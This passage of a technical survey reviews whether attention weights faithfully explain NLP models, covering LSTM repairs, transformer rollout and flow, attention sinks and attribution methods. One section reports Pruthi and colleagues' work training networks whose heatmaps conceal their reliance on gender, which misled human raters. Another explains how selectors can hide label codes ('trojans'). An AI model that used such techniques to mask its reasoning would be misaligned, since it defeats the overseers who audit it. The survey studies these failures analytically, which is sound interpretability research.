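with $\lambda$ setting how much the second term counts. On IMDb, one such network scored 0.906. Its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, and its weights by 0.405 on the scale that ends at 0.69. Adversaries with comparable scores also existed for the other three datasets. For a given change in the predictions, though, their weights differed less from the original than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. SST was the exception, because there the weights could change almost arbitrarily at little cost to the predictions.

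Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a trained network can reach nearly the same predictions with very different weights, and said this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one true, faithful explanation. Their main defence of attention was that these adversarial weights are worse, since on IMDb and SST they guided the word-level model less well than uniform weights did. The Anemia dataset was an exception, which they attributed to its skewed labels and to a few words that determine the diagnosis.

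### Tasks that depend on attention

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that the other studies had drawn general conclusions from tasks where attention matters little. When there is only one input text, the score at each position depends only on the vector there and constants fixed by training. They compared the resulting weight to a gate that controls how much of the vector gets through, and argued that it doesn't show the reasons for a prediction. When there are two texts, the score also depends on the other text, and in translation it depends on the decoder's hidden state.

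Training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by at most 1 percentage point in single-text classification and by 27 to 50 points on sentence pairs and question answering. In translation, it lowered BLEU by 9 to 11 points. On IMDb, training with uniform weights lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, but imposing them on a network already trained with attention lowered it by 6.3. The difference supports the point that a network can rely on attention even if one trained differently could do without it.

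The large drops in accuracy on pairs of texts result partly from the network's design. In the main SNLI network that Vashishth and colleagues describe, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of vectors from the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the output only by changing the weights. When the weights are made uniform, the second sentence has no effect, and accuracy falls from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three labels.

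This is strong evidence that the weights affect the model's decision, but it doesn't show that the heatmap is right. A heatmap of the first sentence shows none of the words in the second, however much they matter. A large loss also doesn't mean that the weights rank the first sentence's words correctly. In Jain and Wallace's LSTMs, attention matched gradients no better on SNLI than on film reviews, and less well on CNN questions.

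Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the prediction. On IMDb, the annotators judged them relevant in 84% of cases with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights, yet the network still classified 84% of the reviews correctly with shuffled weights. On bAbI, shuffling reduced the share of correct answers from 98% to 24%. The annotators were judging plausibility, but the drop in accuracy reflects the network's own behavior and shows that the positions of the weights mattered far more on bAbI than on IMDb.

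### Evidence about routes

Wiegreffe and Pinter presented their adversarial models for another purpose, but these may provide the best evidence that recurrence can make a heatmap misleading. On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM scored 0.905. The word-level model scored only 0.700 with the same attention weights, below the 0.863 it reached with uniform weights. The weights must therefore have fallen largely on words that were poor evidence on their own, yet the LSTM still classified most reviews correctly. The most natural explanation is that its recurrence carried evidence from other words to the positions it attended to. The pattern was the same on SST, where the LSTM scored 0.815 and the word-level model scored 0.592.

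This shows what an LSTM can do when trained to produce unusual weights. The original LSTM's weights guided the word-level model well, so recurrence probably distorted that LSTM's heatmaps much less. Even so, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, accept that mixing is a problem in ordinary networks and advise testing attention separately for each task.

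Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders, especially the leave-one-out version, gives more direct evidence about ordinary networks. It supports the part of the 2017 objection that concerns mixing. Their experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights mainly address whether different weights can produce much the same prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that these experiments don't show the original heatmap to be false. Mixing can make alternative weights easier to find, but a network without mixing can have them too.

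Attention would still be an incomplete explanation if recurrence did not mix information between tokens. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) considered that neither side of the dispute had offered a solid theoretical foundation. Their paper, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyses a network with a single attention layer and no recurrence. Each vector it averages comes from one token and its position, yet attention and gradients still give quite different explanations. In one example, attention ranks "popular" as the most important word in a text, while none of the gradient-based methods does. As in Serrano and Smith's experiments, the attention weight leaves out what the vector at that position contributes.

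## Attempts to close the other routes, 2020 onwards

A recurrent network below an attention layer mixes information from different words. Removing the network prevents this but often lowers accuracy. In 2020, two research groups instead kept the LSTM and changed its design or training, hoping to make the attention weights a better guide to individual words.

### Making the hidden states less alike

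Attention weights matter little when the hidden states they multiply are nearly alike. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argued that this is a problem in ordinary LSTMs. They measured the similarity of the $m$ states in a text by their conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean state $\bar h$:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\cos(h_t, \bar h)$$

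Conicity is 1 when all the states point the same way. The LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77, depending on the dataset, while vectors pointing in random directions would have scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

They tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM computes each new state $\hat h_t$ as usual and then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as $\bar h_t$, the mean of the earlier states:

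$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top \bar h_t}{\bar h_t^\top \bar h_t}\,\bar h_t$$

The diversity LSTM keeps the usual equations but adds conicity to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = -p(y) + \lambda \cdot \text{conicity}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer, and $\lambda$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. In each pair of results below, the ordinary LSTM's figure comes first and the diversity LSTM's second. The correlations are Pearson's, which depend less than Kendall's τ on the order of unimportant words.

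| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy | Accuracy with no recurrence | Correlation of attention with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8% → 80.0% | 80.1% | 0.62 → 0.79 |
| IMDb | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5% → 88.5% | 88.3% | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 → 0.05 | 93.7% → 92.9% | 87.9% | 0.43 → 0.77 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2% → 77.0% | 75.4% | 0.38 → 0.26 |
| bAbI task 1 | 0.56 → 0.07 | 99.1% → 100% | 42.0% | 0.33 → 0.91 |
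| CNN | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1% → 58.2% | 37.4% | 0.45 → 0.66 |

The diversity LSTM's accuracy mostly stayed about the same, though it fell five points on the CNN questions. The orthogonal LSTM's accuracy varied more, falling nine points on CNN and rising 16 on the second bAbI task. On SST and IMDb, the diversity LSTM did about as well as a network with no recurrence, so there was little reason to keep the LSTM.

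Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially, and erasing the most heavily weighted states usually changed the predicted label sooner. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Annotators preferred the new heatmaps in 62% of cases on SNLI and 99% on the first bAbI task, but their preference is evidence only that the heatmaps are plausible.

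Low conicity doesn't mean that each state describes its own word. Swapping the states between positions would leave conicity unchanged, so a network whose states were all off by one position could still have low conicity. On the first bAbI task, the diversity LSTM answered every question correctly, while the network without recurrence got only 42% right, so recurrence must still have been mixing information between positions.

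### Tying each state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, aimed at the mixing itself. They suspected that an LSTM trained only to classify a text has no reason to keep a word's identity in the state at that position. One of their remedies, called tying, penalises the distance between each state $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of its own word:

$$L_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

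where $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-token network used earlier, recurrence adds 80% of the first input to the second state, so the penalty is 0.32 for $\delta = 1$. Reducing the share to 10% lowers the penalty to 0.005. Training can still pay that price where context is useful.

They also tried hiding 15% of the words and training the LSTM to predict them from its states. This encourages the states to retain information about words, but a state can predict a hidden word only from the words around it, so the method also encourages some mixing of information between words. A third variant attaches each word's embedding to its state. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 100, and how far they dropped when the researchers shuffled the trained weights.

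| Dataset | F1, ordinary LSTM | F1, tying | Drop, ordinary LSTM | Drop, embedding attached | Drop, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 | 83.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 95.9 | 95.0 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 | 91.4 | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| IMDb | 88.3 | 87.1 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 92.4 | 91.3 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 |

Attaching the embedding guarantees that a state contains its own word, but it hardly changed the effect of shuffling on four of the five datasets. Tying also discourages the state from containing anything else, and it made shuffling more harmful on all five. The effect of shuffling therefore seems to depend more on whether a state contains other words than on whether it contains its own.

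Tutek and Šnajder found a likely reason by treating each position as a small classifier. The final layer is linear, so the network's score is a weighted average of the scores it would give to each state alone:

$$w^\top\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) + b = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w^\top h_t + b)$$

In an ordinary LSTM, most positions in an example sentence, even those of neutral words, gave nearly the same probability as the final prediction. Across correctly classified AG News articles, the average probability of the right label at a single position was 0.89. Tying lowered this average to 0.62, closer to the 0.5 that would favour neither label.

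A large drop after shuffling shows that the network depends on its attention weights, but it doesn't prove that the highlighted words mattered. Tutek and Šnajder say that their method isn't foolproof and that most of the datasets have no human annotations of the relevant words. The problem also gets worse in deeper networks. In a three-layer LSTM without tying, shuffling lowered the score by only 0.7 points on SST and 1.4 on IMDb. Tying raised these drops to 13.9 and 21.3 points, but the researchers call their multilayer results far from conclusive.

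In their survey *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report a study in which training for sparse weights, concentrated on a few words, generally reduced agreement between attention and other measures. Sparse weights may make the heatmap look clearer, but they do not stop words from mixing below the attention layer.

### When attention weights are kept low

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) restricted the attention layer instead. They trained networks with a penalty for putting attention on chosen words that the task required, to test whether low weights on those words meant the networks had stopped using them.

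In one task, a network had to tell from a short biography whether someone was a physician or a surgeon. The researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, which made gender a useful clue. In another task, the label was a person's gender, determined only by the pronouns. In a third, they attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention to the review.

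| Task | Network | Accuracy without the chosen words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention on the words | With the penalty: accuracy, attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Embeddings only | 93.8% | 96.3%, 51.4% | 96.2%, 1.3% |
| Occupation | Bidirectional LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.7%, under 0.01% |
| Gender | Embeddings only | 66.8% | 100%, 99.2% | 99.2%, 0.8% |
| Gender | Bidirectional LSTM | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
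| Film reviews | Embeddings only | 48.9% | 70.7%, 48.4% | 48.4%, 8.7% |
| Film reviews | Bidirectional LSTM | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 61.0%, 0.07% |

On the gender task, the LSTM's attention to pronouns fell almost to zero, yet it still classified every biography correctly. To find out how, Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training. The LSTM still got over 99% right, so the information must have reached other positions through recurrence. This is direct evidence for the 2017 objection, because the LSTM could classify almost every biography correctly using a route that the heatmap doesn't show.

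The embedding-only network had no such route, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weights were zero. It had been relying on the length of the pronouns' embeddings, which grew much longer during training and made up for the pronouns' small weights.

Film reviews were the exception: the penalty reduced the simple network to guessing and lowered the LSTM's score by 16 points. The alternatives to attention therefore didn't work equally well on every task.

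The researchers also showed three graduate students attention heatmaps from the occupation LSTMs. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention and none when they saw the altered attention, although the altered network still used gender. They rated the altered heatmaps nearly as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4). Three people is a very small sample, and ordinary training includes no such penalty. Still, the experiment shows that a low attention weight does not prove that a network ignored a word, particularly when whoever trained it has a reason to hide that the word was used.

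### Information in the weights themselves

Even with no recurrence and vectors of fixed size, a word can still affect the output by changing the weights. Bai and colleagues proposed that later layers might learn to use information encoded in the weights, and tested this on IMDb reviews. Their attention layer computed its weights from the whole review but could assign them only to the first five words or to four extra tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D". Every review had the same four tokens, so their presence gave no information about the label.

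When the network simply summed the weighted vectors, it put 68% of its attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on "B", "C" and "D" together in negative ones. The choice of token had come to encode the label, so a heatmap of a positive review would show a heavily weighted "A" but not which words made the review positive.

The researchers propose two ways to discourage such codes. One trains the later layers with random weights first, so that they can't learn a code, and then freezes them while the attention layer learns. The other gives each training example an importance of

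$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

where $m$ is its pattern of attention weights and $y$ its label. Examples whose label is easy to guess from the weights alone therefore count for less. In the summing network, random weights cut attention to the four tokens to 7% in positive reviews and 21% in negative ones, while reweighting cut it to about 7% in both.

### Predicting from selected words only

A stricter design uses two networks. A selector reads the text and chooses a few words, and a predictor sees only those words. Training rewards a correct prediction and charges for length, for example with

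$$R = p(y \mid Z) - \alpha\,|Z|$$

where $Z$ is the set of chosen words, $|Z|$ is its length and $\alpha$ is the price per word. Mohankumar and colleagues used this reward to find short selections that were enough for their finished LSTMs, and accuracy stayed within 5% of that on full sentences.

Unlike attention, the design guarantees that changing an unselected word can't change the prediction as long as the selection stays the same, because no hidden state or memory cell carries that word to the predictor. This is why Bastings and Filippova say such models can guarantee faithful explanations.

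The guarantee doesn't cover how the selector made its choice. Suppose it picks "good" from most favourable reviews, but picks "film" whenever it finds "not good". The predictor can learn that "film" means a negative review. The explanation then shows the word "film", although "not" determined the outcome. Many such codes are possible, since a selector can choose three words from a 30-word sentence in 4,060 ways and needs only two of those selections to signal positive or negative. Bastings and Filippova mention this weakness briefly, using the term "trojans".

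Bai and colleagues found strong evidence of it in L2X, a method that trains a selector to explain another model. They let the selector see that model's output as well as the text. When they gave the original model only the ten selected words from each IMDb review, it reproduced its own output 48.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% when the selector hadn't seen the output. The selected words were often common ones like "and". Training first with random selections raised the 48.8% figure to 97.1%. But on images of handwritten digits, the same remedy lowered the rate from 94.9% to 66.3%, while reweighting raised it to 99.8%. Neither remedy is reliable enough to use without checking.

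### Whether attention is worth repairing

Bastings and Filippova recommend methods that cover the whole computation, and they question the purpose of these repairs. Researchers often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients. Bastings and Filippova ask why researchers don't just use gradients if they are good enough to serve as the standard. Even where Mohankumar and colleagues succeeded, they produced a new network whose attention looks more like integrated gradients, when they could have run integrated gradients on the original network.

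That argument is strong for explaining an existing model but weaker for designing a new one, because closing a route removes a source of confusion, whereas an attribution method can only include it in its total.

Bastings and Filippova accept other reasons for studying attention. They consider it legitimate to investigate what a transformer's attention layers do, and they cite a study in which heatmaps from attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. Such a heatmap can be useful even if it doesn't show what caused the output.

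### The causal objection

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) reject attention as an explanation on philosophical grounds. They rely on James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which an explanation must show what would have happened if things had been different. Finding that out requires a surgical intervention, which changes one variable while holding fixed the others that affect the outcome.

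They argue that the 2019 experiments on attention weights don't meet this standard, because attention is the last stage of a long computation and the experiments held only some of the other variables fixed. Since they believe a deep network doesn't allow surgical interventions on attention, they conclude that attention, by definition, can't be a causal explanation. They also fault Jain and Wallace for treating counterintuitive weights as a sign of failure, because a surprising cause can be real.

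The claim of impossibility seems too strong. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of causal methods, treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph. A researcher can read and replace the value of every variable in that graph. Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed while they changed the attention weights, which isolates the effect of those weights in that network. The remaining objection is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that the network might never produce such a combination of states and weights.

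Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes interchange interventions, which partly avoid this problem. The researcher runs the network on a second input, copies the value of one component, and inserts it into the run on the first input. The network computed the inserted value itself, although the combination of that value with the rest of the first run may still be new.

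*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) intervenes on attention in models that answer some questions about images correctly only after extra internal reasoning steps. With those steps removed, changing only how attention was spread over the image, while keeping its total fixed, restored some of the correct answers, so the distribution of attention does affect the output. But even an ideal distribution recovered only 49% to 60% of the answers that had depended on the extra steps, so attention accounted for only part of their benefit.

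Interventions are harder to interpret in large networks. A transformer layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how doubts about heatmaps led researchers to start intervening on heads directly. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that later components can partly compensate when a head is removed, so the measured effect depends on the rest of the network as well as the head. This was much less of a concern with the small classifiers of 2019, which had only a final layer after attention.

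Grimsley and colleagues recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones. In a separate paper, *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley argues that many non-causal accounts also fail for deep networks, which makes the recommendation difficult to act on. Grimsley blames existing theories of explanation for this failure rather than the networks.

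### Language models built to be interpretable

The same approach of designing the explanation into the network has since been applied to language models. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, which has a module between its transformer and output layer that represents the text in terms of named concepts. The company extracted over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label more than a trillion tokens of training data.

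The module adds its concept vectors together, so the score $\ell_y$ for a possible output token $y$ splits exactly into parts. In simplified form,

$$\ell_y = \sum_k c_k\,(v_k^\top W_y) + r^\top W_y$$

where $c_k$ is the strength of concept $k$, $v_k$ is its vector, $W_y$ is the output layer's vector for $y$, and $r$ is everything the named concepts leave out. Unlike an attention weight, each term takes into account the size of the vector and whether it raises or lowers the score. The remainder $r$ is still a way around the named concepts, although Madsen and colleagues report that less of the prediction depends on it as training compute increases.

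Interpretability appears to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. Training models with and without the concept module, across a thousandfold range of compute, gives a better measure. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. The module accounts for 4% of the parameters in Steerling-8B.

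The exact sum covers only what happens after the transformer has finished, so it shows which concepts raised an output token's score but not which input words activated those concepts. Madsen and colleagues still need an attribution method to trace an output back to its input tokens, because the transformer's attention layers have already mixed information from the tokens many times.

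## Transformers multiply the routes, 2020 to 2025

A transformer has no hidden state or memory cell that passes from one token to the next, so information can move between positions only through attention. This removes two of the three influences named in the 2017 objection. The full set of attention weights shows every place where one position could have picked up information from another, which seems to favour heatmaps. But that set covers many layers, each with several heads, and the weights don't show how much each head added or what later layers did with it.

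### What one layer computes

At each position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, usually combined with information about the token's position, and every layer adds its output to the vector.

Each attention head computes three vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The score that position $i$ gives position $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key. The head turns these scores into weights as usual and uses them to average the values. After the heads comes a feed-forward layer, a small network that works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer computes

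$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j), \qquad x_i'' = x_i' + \mathrm{FF}(x_i')$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ at position $i$ gives position $j$, and $f^h(x_j)$ is the value vector in the form in which the head adds it to the stream.

A heatmap shows only one head's attention weights, $\alpha^h_{ij}$, and omits the other terms in these equations. BERT's standard version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a single text produces 144 heatmaps.

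### Counting the routes

Take a transformer with two tokens, two layers and one head per layer, and ignore the feed-forward layers for now. Token 1 can reach the final vector at position 2 by four routes:

- The head in layer 1 copies it to position 2, and it stays there in the residual stream.
- It stays at position 1 in layer 1, and the head in layer 2 copies it to position 2.
- The head in layer 1 copies it from position 1 back into position 1, and the head in layer 2 copies that to position 2.
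- The head in layer 1 copies it to position 2, and the head in layer 2 copies it from position 2 back into position 2.

At each layer, token 1's influence can also pass through the feed-forward layer or skip it, which makes 16 routes. Token 1 can also change the attention weights by affecting the queries and keys, which adds more routes.

With $n$ tokens, $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, the number of routes between two different positions, without feed-forward layers or changes to the weights, is

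$$\frac{(1+nH)^L - 1}{n}.$$

When BERT reads 128 tokens, there are more than $10^{36}$ routes. As with recurrent networks, this count is a poor measure of how much influence a heatmap misses, but there are too many routes to list one by one.

### Why position 5 stops standing for word 5

By layer 9, the vector at position 5 has taken in information from other positions eight times. The fifth column of that layer's attention heatmap therefore doesn't represent only the fifth word, though people often read it that way. A model trained to predict the next word also uses the final vector at position 5 to predict word 6.

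In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) traced the residual stream and found that by the middle layers, the vectors were much less similar to their own tokens' embeddings. When they shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, the heatmaps still looked linguistically structured. They give no figures for either result. Lower similarity is fairly weak evidence that a word's identity has been lost, because a layer can change a vector's direction without erasing the information it contains.

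How well the representation at a position reflects the word there may depend on the layer and on how the model was trained. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes a study by Voita and colleagues in which models trained to fill in masked words, as BERT is, temporarily lost the identity of tokens and then rebuilt it in the last layers. In models trained to predict the next word, information about earlier words faded instead.

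### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace the weights in deep layers back to the input tokens. They average the heads of each layer into one matrix $W$, whose row $i$ lists the weights that position $i$ gives every position. To allow for the residual stream, they mix in the identity matrix $I$:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

Their first method, attention rollout, treats the entries of $A$ as proportions and multiplies the matrices of all the layers:

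$$R = A_L \cdots A_2 A_1$$

Suppose the weights in a two-layer network are

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Mixing in the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.20 \\ 0.45 & 0.55 \end{pmatrix}.$$

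In the layer 2 heatmap, position 2 gives position 1 a weight of only 0.2, but rollout attributes 45% of the final vector at position 2 to token 1. That 45% is the sum of the four routes listed earlier (0.20, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.16). Most of it (0.36) comes from the two routes where token 1 had already reached position 2 in layer 1. This is the same kind of mixing that recurrence causes below an attention layer.

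Their other method, attention flow, treats the entries of $A$ as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from each token to the final vector. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, token 1 can send 0.1 through position 1 and 0.4 through position 2, for a total of 0.5. Token 2 can send 0.1 and 0.6, for a total of 0.7. These scores don't have to add up to 1. Flow is also slower to compute than rollout. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by about 16 for flow and 4 for rollout.

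Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token, measured the effect on the probability of the right answer, and computed how well each method's ranking of the words matched these effects. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

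| Method | Replacing words, layer 1 | Replacing words, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In the top layer, rollout and flow did far better than raw attention. In the first layer, raw attention did almost as well as either of them, probably because the vectors there still stand for single words, but its correlation was about −0.1 in layers 3 and 4. Rollout and flow also had little advantage on a smaller version of BERT that classified film reviews. The correlations with gradients on that model were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, so none of the methods agreed with gradients to any useful extent.

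Both methods use only the attention weights, so they leave out the value vectors, the feed-forward layers and the effect of tokens on the weights. They also assume an equal split between attention and the residual stream, although a layer may add a great deal or almost nothing. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) also point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that rollout gives the same map whichever output one wants to explain, and doesn't separate evidence for an output from evidence against it.

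### Weighting by the size of the vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, added the value vectors. A head's output is a sum of terms $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$, so they measure the length of each term,

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \rVert,$$

and not just $\alpha_{ij}$. This corrects the problem in the two-token example, where the weights ignored the size of what they multiplied.

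In BERT, rarer words tend to have longer value vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's rarity is almost unrelated to its attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words by shortening their value vectors, which a heatmap of the attention weights would not show.

They also compared weights and lengths on German-to-English word alignment, the test that Ding, Xu and Koehn had used for gradients. The part of a transformer that writes the translation produces one word at a time and takes each word as input before producing the next. The researchers aligned each English word using attention either from the step that produced it or from the following step, when the word was an input. The table gives alignment error rates for the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

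| Attention taken from | Weights | Lengths |
|---|---|---|
| The step that produces the word | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| The step that takes it in as input | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Including the lengths gave better results in both cases. The resulting error rate of 25.0% was lower than the 36.4% that Ding, Xu and Koehn reached by averaging gradients over noisy inputs. But reading the attention one step later helped much more than adding the lengths. Much of the poor alignment reported for transformers may therefore have come from matching the weights to the wrong word.

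The measure still covers only one layer, and it leaves out the residual stream, the feed-forward layers and the mixing of information between tokens in earlier layers. It also captures a vector's length but not its direction, so two long vectors both look important even if they cancel each other out.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, attention heads put a large share of their weight on the first token, almost regardless of what it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The likely reason is that a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful, as with the function words in Rocktäschel and colleagues' example. In a left-to-right model, the first token is the only one available to every position. If that token's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

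BERT puts similar weight on the separator token, a marker placed between and after passages. In the 992 Wikipedia extracts that Kobayashi and colleagues studied, separators had large weights but contributed little because their value vectors were short. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The end-of-sentence marker in the translation system showed the same pattern. These results support an earlier suggestion that BERT's heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to add.

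Attention sinks are the clearest case of a large weight with little contribution, because one head in one layer is enough to explain the mismatch. They can still affect the output by reducing the weights on other tokens. If a sink has a weight of 0.9, removing it would make every other weight ten times as large. This effect appears to be small in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues cite a finding that changing the weights on separators didn't affect its predictions of masked words.

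Sinks also distort rollout. In a left-to-right model, the first position can read only itself, so rollout never redistributes the first token's credit to other tokens. If every later position gives the first token a weight of 0.5, rollout over 12 layers credits that token with 97% of every later position's final vector, regardless of how much the token contributes. Abnar and Zuidema expected some such bias, because later tokens are hidden from earlier positions, and recommended adjusting for how many tokens each position can see. That adjustment wouldn't remove the effect of a sink, because a sink gets far more than an equal share of attention.

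### Attention weights combined with gradients

A weight may also matter little because later layers ignore what the head adds. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, took this into account by applying integrated gradients to the attention weights themselves. If $A$ holds all the weights in one layer and $F$ is the network's output for a fixed text, the scores for head $h$ are

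$$\mathrm{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(rA)}{\partial A_h}\,dr$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The interpolation path runs from no attention at all in that layer to the real weights. The gradient passes through the value vectors and everything above them, so a large weight gets a low score if it hardly affects the output.

In one pair of sentences that BERT classified as contradictory, the separator token had large attention weights but low scores. The connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest scores.

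Hao and colleagues tested their scores more rigorously by removing heads. Accuracy collapsed when they removed the two highest-scoring heads from every layer, but fell much less when they chose heads by average attention weight. They also compared their scores with an existing gradient-based method for choosing which heads to remove. The two methods worked about equally well in general, but on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, BERT with only 10% of its heads left got about 60% right using their scores and 40% using the gradient-based method.

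They then used the scores to find word patterns that BERT relied on too heavily. When they added one such pattern to the first sentence of each pair, BERT's accuracy on pairs where the first sentence implies the second fell from 82.9% to 0.8%. As in Mudrakarta and colleagues' work, the attributions predicted how the model would fail.

The method has two weaknesses. Halfway along the interpolation path, each position's weights add up to 0.5, whereas the weights from a softmax always add up to 1. The method also treats each weight as an independent input, so a token that matters only by drawing weight away from others gets a score of zero.

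Chefer and colleagues combined gradients with rollout. They replace the weights in each layer with

$$\bar A = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\big(\nabla A_h \odot R_h\big)^+$$

and multiply these matrices across layers as before. Here $\nabla A_h$ is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to head $h$'s weights, and the $+$ sets negative numbers to zero. $R_h$ is the relevance of those weights according to a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Unlike rollout, this gives a different map for each possible output.

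They tested the method on a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs by treating small squares of each one as tokens. The table's middle columns give average accuracy as they masked 10% to 90% of the pixels, starting with either the most or the least relevant.

| Method | Most relevant masked first (lower is better) | Least relevant masked first (higher is better) | Pixels that match the object's outline |
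|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 24.0% | 45.6% | 67.8% |
| Rollout | 20.1% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Standard relevance propagation | 41.9% | 43.5% | 51.1% |
| Chefer and colleagues, without the gradient | 18.2% | 52.9% | 77.7% |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.0% | 54.2% | 79.7% |

Rollout came fairly close to the full method on both masking tests. Standard relevance propagation covers the whole network but did worse than raw attention on every measure, so including more routes doesn't guarantee a better map. The last column measures plausibility more than faithfulness, because a classifier may need only part of an object or may rely on the background.

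Setting negative numbers to zero hides evidence against an output. In a film review, the map for "positive" couldn't show that "not" counted against that output. It would also show nothing for a head that only lowered the score.

### Relevance propagation through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides an output backwards through the network, and the total is meant to stay the same at every layer. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If a weight of 0.9 multiplies a value of 2, the product is 1.8. The usual rule would assign 1.8 to both the weight and the value, doubling the total. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares so that each gets 0.9.

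According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and didn't redistribute relevance through the feed-forward layers.

Achtibat and colleagues introduced a more complete version, AttnLRP, in 2024. It has rules for attention, matrix products and normalisation as well as ordinary layers. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes its efficient form as

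$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

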